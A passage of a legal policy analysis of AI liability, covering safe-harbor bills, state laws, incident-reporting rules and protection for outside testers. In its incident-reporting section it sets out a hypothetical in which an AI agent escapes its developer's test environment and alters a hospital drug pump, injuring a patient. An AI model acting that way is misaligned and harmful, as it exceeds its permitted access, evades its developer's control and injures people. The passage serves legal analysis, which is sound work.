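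Who reads a report matters as much as whether it is protected. Hospitals and pilots became willing to send reports to specialists who promised to keep names or documents confidential. This doesn't show that they would have published the same reports. System cards are public, and a developer's customers, competitors and opponents all read them. A confidential channel could lead developers to tell experts more while parents learn nothing new about the chatbot's dosing errors.

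Only Michigan's program and its successors in Massachusetts were designed to tell injured people what had happened and compensate them. Researchers also measured liability costs most directly in these programs, and the costs did not rise. But the hospitals had to do more than disclose injuries. They had to investigate each one, train staff to discuss it and set money aside for compensation. Their results therefore don't show whether an AI developer's liability costs would rise if it copied only the disclosure.

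## Immunity or a legal defense in exchange for documentation

Most of the older reporting systems left injured people free to sue. Some AI bills would instead weaken or remove an injured person's claim if the developer documents how its model works and fails. The state laws that have passed protect developers mainly from penalties sought by officials, while broad protection from victims' lawsuits exists only in proposals.

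### The terms of the RISE Act

The most detailed proposal is the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced that June. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for a product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. The professional must hold a license, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment. This definition includes doctors, lawyers and engineers but not a parent asking a chatbot about a child's medicine, so the bill wouldn't affect suits like the Raines'.

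The broad definition of a developer covers companies that train a model, control what the product does, or sell another company's model under their own brand. The immunity also extends to claims by people who aren't clients. If an engineer relied on an AI product's faulty calculation and a bridge collapsed, the pedestrians underneath could lose their claims against the developer.

In return, the developer must publish two documents before release and keep them current. The model card describes the training data, tests, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including the hidden text it receives before a user's first question and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. The developer may redact trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and must explain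 each redaction in writing. The developer must also give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes.

A developer loses the immunity if it acts recklessly or engages in willful misconduct. The bill also preserves state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode.

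The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), went to the Commerce Committee. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), lists no further activity. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list dated August 3, includes only one enacted federal AI statute, on sexual images published without consent.

### A dosing error that appears in the card

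Suppose the medical chatbot's developer sells a version to hospitals. Like Alder, it found 40 dosing errors in 1,000 conversations and added a filter that reduced them to 2. The card and the notice to doctors report both figures. A doctor follows a wrong recommendation that the filter missed, and a child suffers an injury with $5 million in damages.

To claim immunity, the developer must show that the wrong dose was an "error" under the RISE Act. The definition covers a product's failure at a task it is presented as able to perform, and false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Foreseeability usually helps the claimant, but a developer relying on the second part of the definition must show it, and a model card that lists dosing errors is good evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

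The developer would probably keep its immunity because it disclosed the flaw and the filter makes recklessness hard to prove. The child's family could still sue the doctor, but would normally have to prove that the doctor was careless. If the doctor checked the dose as a careful doctor would and still missed the mistake, the family might recover nothing from anyone. The bill creates no fund for such patients and doesn't require developers or doctors to carry insurance.

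The RISE Act would remove design and negligence claims as well as failure-to-warn claims. This goes well beyond existing law, under which a good warning doesn't excuse an unsafe design.

### A dosing error that the developer left out

Now suppose the developer finds the 40 errors before release and doesn't mention them anywhere. Because it hasn't described a known failure mode, it doesn't qualify for immunity, and the family doesn't have to prove that the omission caused the injury. If the developer also told the hospital that the doses were reliable, it could face a claim for knowing misrepresentation.

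The family still has to find out about the test. The bill doesn't specify who must prove that the documentation was complete, or whether the family can obtain the developer's logs before a judge rules on immunity. Courts usually require the defendant to prove such a defense, which would give the family a reason to demand the logs. But if judges dismissed cases because a card looked complete, hiding the errors could protect a developer better than disclosing them.

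The rules are looser for a flaw the developer discovers after release. If it learns of the dosing errors on March 1, it has until March 31 to update its documents. A child injured on March 20 would have no claim against the developer unless the developer acted recklessly. If the developer still hasn't updated the documents when a child is injured on April 10, it loses immunity only if the missing update caused the injury. The developer could argue that the doctor never read model cards, so an updated one would have made no difference.

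The drafting makes this worse, because the update rule refers to the paragraph about the card and the specification, while the notice to professionals is in the next paragraph. A court might conclude that the developer didn't have to update the notice, which is the document a doctor is most likely to read.

A developer that never tests children's doses has no known error to disclose. The bill addresses this mainly by requiring a model card to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. If those peers test children's doses, a card without such tests may fall short. If none of them do, the developer can keep its immunity without testing, unless a court decides that skipping the test was reckless.

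### Illinois's proposal for catastrophes

OpenAI supported a different bargain in Illinois. Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers of the largest models from liability for "critical harms". These are incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. They must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

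The developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report at release summarizing its risk assessments and its response to the risks. The protection would not have covered harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly.

The threshold would, oddly, give victims of a larger disaster a weaker claim. If a careless developer's agent illegally destroyed $900 million of property, the owners could sue for negligence. If the damage reached $1 billion, they would have to prove recklessness or intent, or show that the developer had failed to meet another condition. The bill would not affect a claim by a child injured by a wrong dose, so the developer would gain nothing under it by documenting dosing errors.

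Illinois's bill also asked for less documentation than the RISE Act. It required no update when a developer discovered a flaw after release, and it allowed "appropriate" redactions without written reasons. A developer could skip both documents if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. That exception could give a company a reason not to look closely at what had changed.

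A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Agency access would at least have given someone other than the developer a chance to find problems.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state government relations called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The company backed another bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

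SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official bill history, *SB3444* (2026). On July 6, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to write risk frameworks and have yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

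### Defenses in Texas, Utah and Colorado

Texas's AI law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, comes closest to rewarding developers for finding flaws. It prohibits a short list of intentional acts, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defense if it discovers its violation through outside feedback or testing, including red-teaming. It also has a defense if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognized framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's.

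Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation before facing a suit. An unintended dosing error would rarely violate the law, so the developer would seldom need this defense. The injured child's family could still sue for negligence, and the defense would not apply in that case.

Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, required developers of systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to give their customers documentation of known risks. A developer had a defense against the attorney general if it found a violation through feedback, red-teaming or internal review, corrected it, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. Texas's defense depends on discovering the problem, whereas Colorado's also required fixing it, much as the EPA's Audit Policy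 does. Legislators later postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026.

Utah's 2025 law covers chatbots that offer something resembling therapy. It gives a supplier a defense to certain charges of unlicensed or unprofessional practice if the supplier files a detailed safety policy with the state, follows it and keeps records of how it developed the chatbot. The policy must identify foreseeable harm to users and explain how the supplier will respond. A supplier that promises to monitor for suicidal messages and then stops monitoring loses the defense.

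California's SB 813, proposed in 2025, would have had the state approve private organizations to certify AI systems. In the version legislators considered that spring, the developer of a certified system would be presumed in private lawsuits to have taken reasonable care, though an injured person could rebut that presumption with evidence. The bill stalled in a Senate committee in May and did not become law that year.

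| Design | What the developer must do | What it gains | What ends the protection | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (proposal) | Publish a card and specification, and tell professionals about known failures | Immunity for errors in professional use | Recklessness, willful misconduct or inadequate documents | The professional if careless, otherwise the injured person |
| Illinois SB 3444 (failed to leave committee) | Publish and follow a safety protocol, and report test results at release | Immunity for catastrophes | Recklessness, intent or a missed condition | Mostly the victims |
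| California SB 813 (2025 proposal) | Obtain certification | A presumption of reasonable care | Evidence of carelessness | The victim, unless the evidence rebuts the presumption |
| Texas (enacted) | Discover the violation through testing, feedback or review | A defense against the attorney general | No qualifying discovery | The developer, if the victim wins under other law |
| Colorado (2024 version) | Find and correct the violation, and follow a risk framework | A defense against the attorney general | Failure to correct it or follow the framework | The developer, if the victim wins under other law |
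| Utah (enacted) | File and follow a safety policy, and keep records | A defense to certain licensing charges | Departing from the policy | The developer, if the victim wins under other law |

### When the required record removes the protection

Under both the RISE Act and SB 3444, a developer must describe known risks to gain immunity but loses it by acting recklessly. Recklessness usually involves going ahead despite a known risk, so the documentation that earns immunity can also help a claimant defeat it.

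But knowledge alone doesn't prove recklessness. The card would be stronger evidence against a developer that declined a $20,000 filter than against one whose only effective filter also blocked correct emergency advice.

Both bills require developers to document how they responded to risks as well as what they knew. The RISE Act's card must describe safeguards against errors, and Illinois's report had to summarize the steps taken to address identified risks. A developer that fixed what it could would have a record in its favor. One that listed a serious flaw and had no safeguards to describe would be exposed to liability, but the recklessness exception is meant to deny protection to such developers.

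The recklessness exception makes the protection less predictable. Judges often leave recklessness to a jury because it depends on disputed facts, such as what a fix would have cost. A developer that published everything the RISE Act requires might still go through discovery and a trial before learning whether it was immune. Its lawyers might accept that risk, or they might soften the model card's description of the flaw and hope it still met the bill's standard.

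The exception could also discourage testing, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a hospital chatbot has a flaw that will injure five children a year, with damages of $5 million per injury. If the developer never tests for the flaw, there is a 2% chance per injury that a court finds it reckless and orders it to pay, so its expected cost is $500,000 a year. If the developer tests, discloses the flaw and doesn't fix it, the chance rises to 10% because the card proves knowledge. The expected cost is then $500,000 for each injury that still occurs.

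Even if the test were free, it would save the developer money only if disclosure led doctors to prevent more than four of the five injuries. Preventing even one injury would be worth $5 million to the children's families.

Immunity would also remove the pressure that negligence law puts on developers to run reasonable tests. The recklessness exception wouldn't restore that pressure for a flaw that only a test could reveal.

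This circularity is worse for catastrophic risks. A 1% chance of a $200 billion disaster is an expected loss of $2 billion, and a $20 million safeguard costs only 1% of that. A developer that candidly reported the risk but omitted the safeguard could look reckless, so under SB 3444 a company would have had a reason to estimate the risk as low as it plausibly could.

Legislators could reduce the problem by making the protection depend on how the developer responds to a flaw. Colorado's requirement to correct violations does this. For AI models, someone would have to decide how good a correction must be, since few fixes remove a failure completely. Legislators could instead restrict the use of the document as evidence while leaving the injured person's claim intact.

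### The case for predictability and openness

Supporters argue that the current rules penalize developers even when trained professionals use their products responsibly. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) adds that liability standards vary by state and that the uncertainty discourages investment in professional tools. A single national rule would let developers know what they had to publish, but some uncertainty would remain because much would depend on what counted as recklessness.

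The argument for openness is stronger. The specification would show doctors and outside researchers the instructions a product had been given, the kind of information the Raines found in OpenAI's published rules. The RISE Act would also require notices that are clear and conspicuous to professionals, and a system card on a developer's website may not be.

The best reason for limiting the bargain to professional use is probably that professionals can use the information better than most consumers can. A hospital that learned of the 40 dosing errors could require a pharmacist to check every answer, demand a lower price or buy a competitor's product. Its doctors would have good reason to read the notice because they would still be liable for their own mistakes.

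The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, advised Lummis's office on the draft and tentatively endorsed the bill. According to VentureBeat (2025), its policy lead, Daniel Kokotajlo, was concerned that a company could keep its specification secret by giving up the immunity, that 30 days might be too long to wait for a disclosure during a crisis, and that companies might use trade secrecy to justify excessive redactions.

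His first reservation points to a limit on how much openness the bill could produce, because immunity attracts companies only when they would otherwise face substantial liability. Suppose a developer expects to pay $3 million a year in claims over professional use and thinks that keeping its specification secret is worth $10 million a year. It will stay outside the safe harbor. If its expected claims rose to $15 million a year, it would have a reason to publish.

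OpenAI argued that SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The bill required a published protocol, but many large developers already had safety frameworks, and California had made them compulsory for the largest companies. Illinois would have offered extensive immunity in exchange for documents that much of the industry already produced.

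### The case against immunity

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) call it risky to offer safe harbors, or legal protection in exchange for measures such as transparency and outside evaluation, because nobody knows how dangerous AI will be or how well particular safeguards work. They wrote in April 2025, before Lummis introduced her bill. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, published their comments, but the views are the authors' own.

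Their main objection is that a safe harbor gives a developer much less reason to take precautions that aren't on the legislature's list. For example, negligence law would require a $2 million fix that prevents $5 million in chatbot injuries, but refusing it might not be reckless. So a developer protected by the RISE Act could disclose the flaw, refuse the fix and probably keep its immunity. It would save $2 million and leave patients and their doctors with $5 million in losses.

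Weil and Arnold also point out that a developer can already use its compliance with good practices as evidence of reasonable care, so a thorough card can help it even without immunity. This is a good reply to the claim that candor goes unrewarded, though evidence of care gives a developer less certainty than immunity would.

They apply the same reasoning to insurance. An insurer can encourage safety by charging careless companies more, but a company has little reason to buy coverage for victims' losses if the victims cannot sue it. If a legislature required coverage anyway, the premiums would no longer reflect the harm the company might cause.

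Their comments partly support a narrow rule for medicine. They acknowledge that excessive litigation is a bigger concern in fields like healthcare, where people are often injured even when everyone takes proper care, and that limiting liability there may be justified. They consider the case for liability strongest for extreme risks and for harm to people who have no contract with the developer. SB 3444 would have removed liability for many extreme risks. Limiting liability is easier to defend in the field the RISE Act covers, but patients usually have no contract with the company that built their doctor's software.

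Legal experts were harsher about the Illinois bill. Gabriel Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible", Munis reports, because the developer would get almost complete protection for meeting very weak requirements. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that liability doesn't usually depend on a company's state of mind when an extremely dangerous activity causes harm. She expected intent to be very hard to prove in a case about AI.

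When a law rewards developers merely for having a document, they may write one just to tick a box. A developer could fill a card with minor limitations and describe a serious flaw so vaguely that no doctor could act on it. The RISE Act's comparison with industry peers gives some protection, but it works poorly if the whole industry writes vague cards. Outside audits have a similar weakness. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, quotes a warning from the nonprofit The Future Society about "liability-washing", meaning that companies might commission audits to escape responsibility.

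Few of the people who commented for that report discussed safe harbors, and some of those few doubted that AI companies should have them for harm their systems cause. A number favored protecting researchers who test the systems in good faith. That would address a different fear, since it would help outsiders look for flaws without denying compensation to anyone injured by one.

### The Senate's push for more liability

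By September 2026, Senate negotiators were instead working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, so its effect on injured people would depend partly on whether their state-law claims survived.

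On September 29, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design of AI agents and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to both, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the bill by October 1 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

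At a hearing on September 30, Hawley summarized his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). That describes strict liability, but the day before he had announced a recklessness standard. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

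Proof of what a developer knew can decide a case under a recklessness standard but not under strict liability, so the choice of standard matters for documentation. Hawley's bill would give claimants another way to sue, but it could make companies more nervous about recording what their agents do, particularly if criminal charges were possible.

Hawley had already joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in proposing the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and allow product-liability claims against their makers. Hawley's office presents the bill as a way to encourage safe design in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. In October, a House Democrat circulated a separate draft bill to make suing developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

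President Trump and many Republicans resist these proposals, arguing that regulation could help China overtake the United States. Roll Call reports that on the day Hawley announced his bill, AI executives at the White House signed voluntary safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

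## Confidential reports and limits on their use as evidence

Immunity bars claims by people injured by a failure, which makes the developer more willing to document it. Other laws allow those claims and protect only the report that the developer files. They protect the report in five ways, with very different effects in court.

A no-admission clause states that filing a report isn't an admission of fault. A public-records exemption keeps journalists and competitors from obtaining the report from the government. An evidence bar stops people from using the report in a suit for damages. A penalty reduction lowers the fine for a company that reports promptly. Tiered disclosure gives regulators, outside evaluators and the public different amounts of detail.

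### What the AI laws contain and lack

California and New York mainly keep incident reports from the public. The EU's Code of Practice does this too and adds a no-admission statement.

| Tool | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-admission clause | No | No | Yes, in its introductory recitals |
| Public-records exemption | Yes | Yes | Similar, through the AI Act's confidentiality rules |
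| Evidence bar | No | No | No |
| Lower penalty for prompt reporting | No | No | No |
| Tiered disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 makes reports of critical safety incidents "exempt from the California Public Records Act", in the text that AGORA reproduces. The exemption also covers developers' summaries of risk from internal use and reports from employees. The legislature's stated reason for this secrecy was that the information "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident", not that developers feared lawsuits. The act also preserves all "rights or remedies under existing law", so an injured person can still sue and demand the developer's copy of the report in discovery.

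The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a similar exemption and also preserves existing remedies. It lets a large developer argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, saw this provision as the governor's attempt to "dampen the sting of liability". The provision probably changes little, because defendants can usually blame someone else anyway, and it doesn't stop a claimant from quoting the report.

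Neither state prevents its own lawyers from seeing these reports. New York's new AI office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the act. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass them to other state agencies, the Legislature, the governor and the federal government. A developer that reports an incident may therefore be giving evidence to an official who could sue it. A state also cannot decide how federal records law treats a copy it sends to the federal government.

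Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers incidents, the companies that sign agree that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Their agreement doesn't bind a judge or an injured person. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission takes the same position, but that it "remains to be seen" whether the principle will hold in practice.

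The phrase "admission of wrongdoing" also leaves a gap, because the recital doesn't mention defects or causation. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove that a defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove wrongdoing.

### What a lower penalty could do

In California, the penalty for violating SB 53 depends on how serious the violation is, with a maximum of $1 million. New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that reports promptly can hope for leniency, but neither law guarantees it.

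Suppose an incident shows that a developer broke its own safety framework. The penalty for that is $1 million, and hiding the incident would add another $1 million. If the developer reports, it pays $1 million. If it stays silent, it pays $2 million only if the state finds out, so silence costs less on average when the chance of discovery is below 50%. If the law cut the penalty to $250,000 for a prompt report, silence would cost less on average only when that chance was below 12.5%.

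These sums are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. One seriously injured person could recover more than the largest penalty, and a penalty discount doesn't affect that person's suit. The discount therefore helps most with incidents that injured nobody, where the state's penalty is the main legal cost of reporting.

### Clauses for medical devices and consumer products

American regulators have used no-admission clauses for years. Under *21 CFR 803.16* (2014), a company's report about a medical device is "not necessarily an admission" that the device or the company's employees caused or contributed to the event, and the company may deny that it is one. The Food and Drug Administration's release of the report is not necessarily an admission either, and the agency publishes many such reports online. California, by contrast, keeps AI developers' reports confidential but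 does not give developers a no-admission clause.

The clause is most useful when a company must report before it knows what happened. Suppose a pump gives a patient an overdose and the manufacturer reports it within days. A month later, the manufacturer finds that a nurse entered the wrong dose. Because of the clause, it can explain this to a jury without having conceded that the pump was to blame. New York's 72-hour deadline will leave AI developers with the same uncertainty, so the clause would be more useful there than in California, where they have 15 days.

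But the clause does little to stop a report from being used as evidence of what the manufacturer knew. If the pump injures a second patient, that patient can use the report to show that the manufacturer had heard of a possible problem by a certain date, even if the manufacturer conceded nothing in it about the cause. An AI developer's lawyers would also worry about an incident report being used this way.

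A similar clause applies to consumer-product companies. Under *16 CFR 1115.11* (2014), a US federal regulation, they should not delay reporting until they are certain of a defect. In exchange, a company "need not admit, or may specifically deny" that its information supports the conclusion that the product is defective.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which receives these reports, generally can't publish them, but it can if it has issued a formal complaint alleging that the product is a substantial hazard, according to *16 CFR 1101.61* (2014). SB 53 has no such exception, so the exemption still applies to an incident report when the state sues over the incident.

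Another consumer-product rule protects a narrower kind of report much more strongly. Manufacturers must tell the Commission when at least three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same product model end in a settlement or a win for the claimant within a two-year period. PolicyRisk's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade* explains that these reports are safe from subpoenas and discovery in most cases. This does little harm to injured people, because their lawyers can usually find the court files from those lawsuits. The same protection would harm them far more if it covered an AI incident that only the developer knew about.

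### Evidence bars for accident reports

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, writes an accident report that gives its conclusions, including the probable cause. The U.S. Code forbids using any part of that report in a suit for damages over the accident. The investigator's factual report is a separate document, and no statute bars its use in court, according to eCFR's *Definitions*. A crash victim's family can therefore use the investigator's findings about the wreckage and the weather, and hire its own expert to explain the cause.

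A court can exclude evidence because of the document it came from. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a federal court in Washington State struck out a National Transportation Safety Board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, one side had argued that factual information from the Board's investigations is admissible.

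The Board is a neutral investigator, so its rule is an imperfect model for reports that a developer writes about itself. Railroad accident reports are a closer comparison. Under the U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages* (1994), nobody may use the accident report that a railroad company is required to make in a suit for damages over that accident. The bar covers only the report, so an injured passenger can still question the driver and ask for the train's maintenance records.

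### One incident under each design

Suppose that in early March an AI agent escapes its developer's test environment, enters a hospital's network and changes the settings of a drug pump, which injures a patient. The developer learns of this on March 3. Its testers had seen the agent escape the same way in January, and their log shows that nobody fixed the weakness.

This is a critical safety incident in California and New York, because the developer lost control of a model and someone was hurt. New York's deadline would be March 6 and California's March 18. Under the EU Code, a cyberattack requires a report within five days, by March 8. The Code also covers death or serious harm to someone's health that a model contributes to, even if no one lost control of the model, so a chatbot's dosing error could require a report under the Code but not in California.

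The state reporting forms require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could complete either form truthfully without mentioning the January escape. Under the Code, by contrast, the first report must describe the chain of events, the victim and the company's response. The final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must analyze the root cause and any safeguards that failed. An honest analysis would have to include the January escape, so the European report would be more useful to a regulator but also riskier for the developer in a lawsuit.

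The table shows what three people could learn from the developer's report if each design applied.

| Design | Regulator | Injured patient | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records exemption (California, New York) | The full report | Nothing from the state, but can seek the developer's copy after suing | Anonymous yearly totals |
| No-admission clause with publication (medical devices) | The full report | The published report, though the developer can dispute what it proves | The published report |
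| Evidence bar (railroads) | The full report | Can't use the report in the suit, but can use logs and witnesses | The report, unless another law keeps it secret |
| Penalty reduction (environmental audits) | The full report, probably sooner | No change | No change |
| Tiered disclosure (EU Code) | The full report, including causes | Nothing directly, but can ask a court to order disclosure | At most a summary of the model's risks and safeguards |

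In California, the patient's biggest problem may be learning whom to sue. If the hospital thinks the pump malfunctioned, the patient has no reason to suspect an AI developer. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the hospital or the patient, so the explanation could stay in a state office's files. The state's first yearly report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, but it will contain only anonymized, aggregate information.

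A legislature could fix this by requiring developers to tell injured people the basic facts, even if the full report stays confidential. European data-protection law already requires a company to report a serious data breach to the authorities and to notify the people affected if the breach puts them at high risk.

### Protecting the report but not the facts

A legislature adding an evidence bar for AI incidents would have to decide how much the bar covered. A narrow bar would apply only to the report that the developer wrote for the regulator. A broad bar might also apply to "any information submitted" with the report, in which case the developer could attach the January log and keep the patient from using it as evidence.

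Suppose the patient's losses are $5 million, and the patient has a 60% chance of winning with the log as evidence but only a 20% chance without it. If the developer sends the log to the state, the broad bar would cut the expected award from $3 million to $1 million. The developer would have a strong incentive to report, but the $2 million it saves would come out of the patient's expected compensation.

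Under the narrow bar, as with attorney-client privilege, the patient could still obtain the log from the developer and question the testers about what happened in January. The statute should provide that the developer's ordinary work records remain usable as evidence even if the developer attaches them to a report. It should also require a separate factual account, as in accident investigations, so that courts don't exclude testimony from an expert who relies on the facts, as happened in *Olympic Air*.

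Even the narrow bar would put the patient at some disadvantage. The developer's root-cause analysis might explain in two pages what an outside expert would need months to reconstruct. But without protection, the developer's lawyers might have kept those two pages from being written, as lawyers did with many investigations of data breaches. The patient loses less than it seems if the alternative was a vaguer report.

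The narrow bar also helps developers less than its supporters may hope. It removes the added legal risk of explaining an incident to a regulator, but the January log carries as much legal risk as before. A developer that avoids testing because it fears such logs would have no new reason to test. Congress made the rules for railroads and the accident board, whereas a single state's bar might not protect the report in other states' courts.

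### Proposals for confidential reporting

Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers share safety information in tiers. Government agencies would receive the most, including details of how a company trained its models. Other developers and independent experts would be told about test results, incidents and safeguards, but would receive no commercially sensitive details. In the agent's case, they would learn how it escaped and what might have stopped it, but not how the developer built it.

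Only developers that contributed information would receive it from others, so a company that reported nothing would miss warnings about flaws its own models might share. In a voluntary version, developers could also pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they participated in good faith.

To protect reputations, the system could remove a developer's name from a report before other companies and experts saw it, although government agencies would still see the name. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers might guess the developer from the tests described in the report. This is likely because the industry is small. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A report detailed enough to help another developer prevent the escape might also identify the company, especially if the hospital had already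 spoken to the press.

Kolt and colleagues also suggested that regulation could include safe harbors against liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". This could be a narrow rule that nobody can use the report itself as evidence against the developer, or it could block every claim about an incident the developer reported, which would be close to the immunity in the RISE Act. The proposal doesn't specify which, and the injured patient's claim depends on the answer.

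The tiers also leave out the injured. Agencies, competitors and experts would learn about the January escape, but the patient would not. Withholding instructions that attackers could copy may be reasonable, but it is harder to defend withholding the fact that a particular company's agent changed the pump's settings.

### Protection for outside researchers

Outside researchers who test AI models worry that the developer will sue them or cut off their access, because trying to make a model fail can break the developer's terms of service. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but neither it nor New York's act protects outside researchers.

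The EU Code goes further by requiring companies that sign it to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. This access includes the models' written reasoning, where available, and versions with fewer safeguards. The companies also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" over the testing or the publication of findings. Technical retaliation would include closing a researcher's account.

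Evaluators keep this protection only if they follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use findings to threaten anyone. The company can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days, which gives it about six weeks to fix a flaw before attackers can read about it.

The promise covers only evaluators to whom the company grants access, under criteria that the company itself writes and publishes. The access is meant for studying systemic risks, and a company doesn't have to provide it for a model that counts as no more dangerous than one already judged safe. A doctor who uses an ordinary account to test the doses a chatbot recommends for children may get no protection.

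None of this reduces a developer's liability, and it may increase it. If an outside researcher publishes 40 dosing errors found in 1,000 conversations, the developer can't plausibly tell a jury that nobody could have found them. The developer also gains less by avoiding its own tests, because the published results already make it easier for injured people to win lawsuits.
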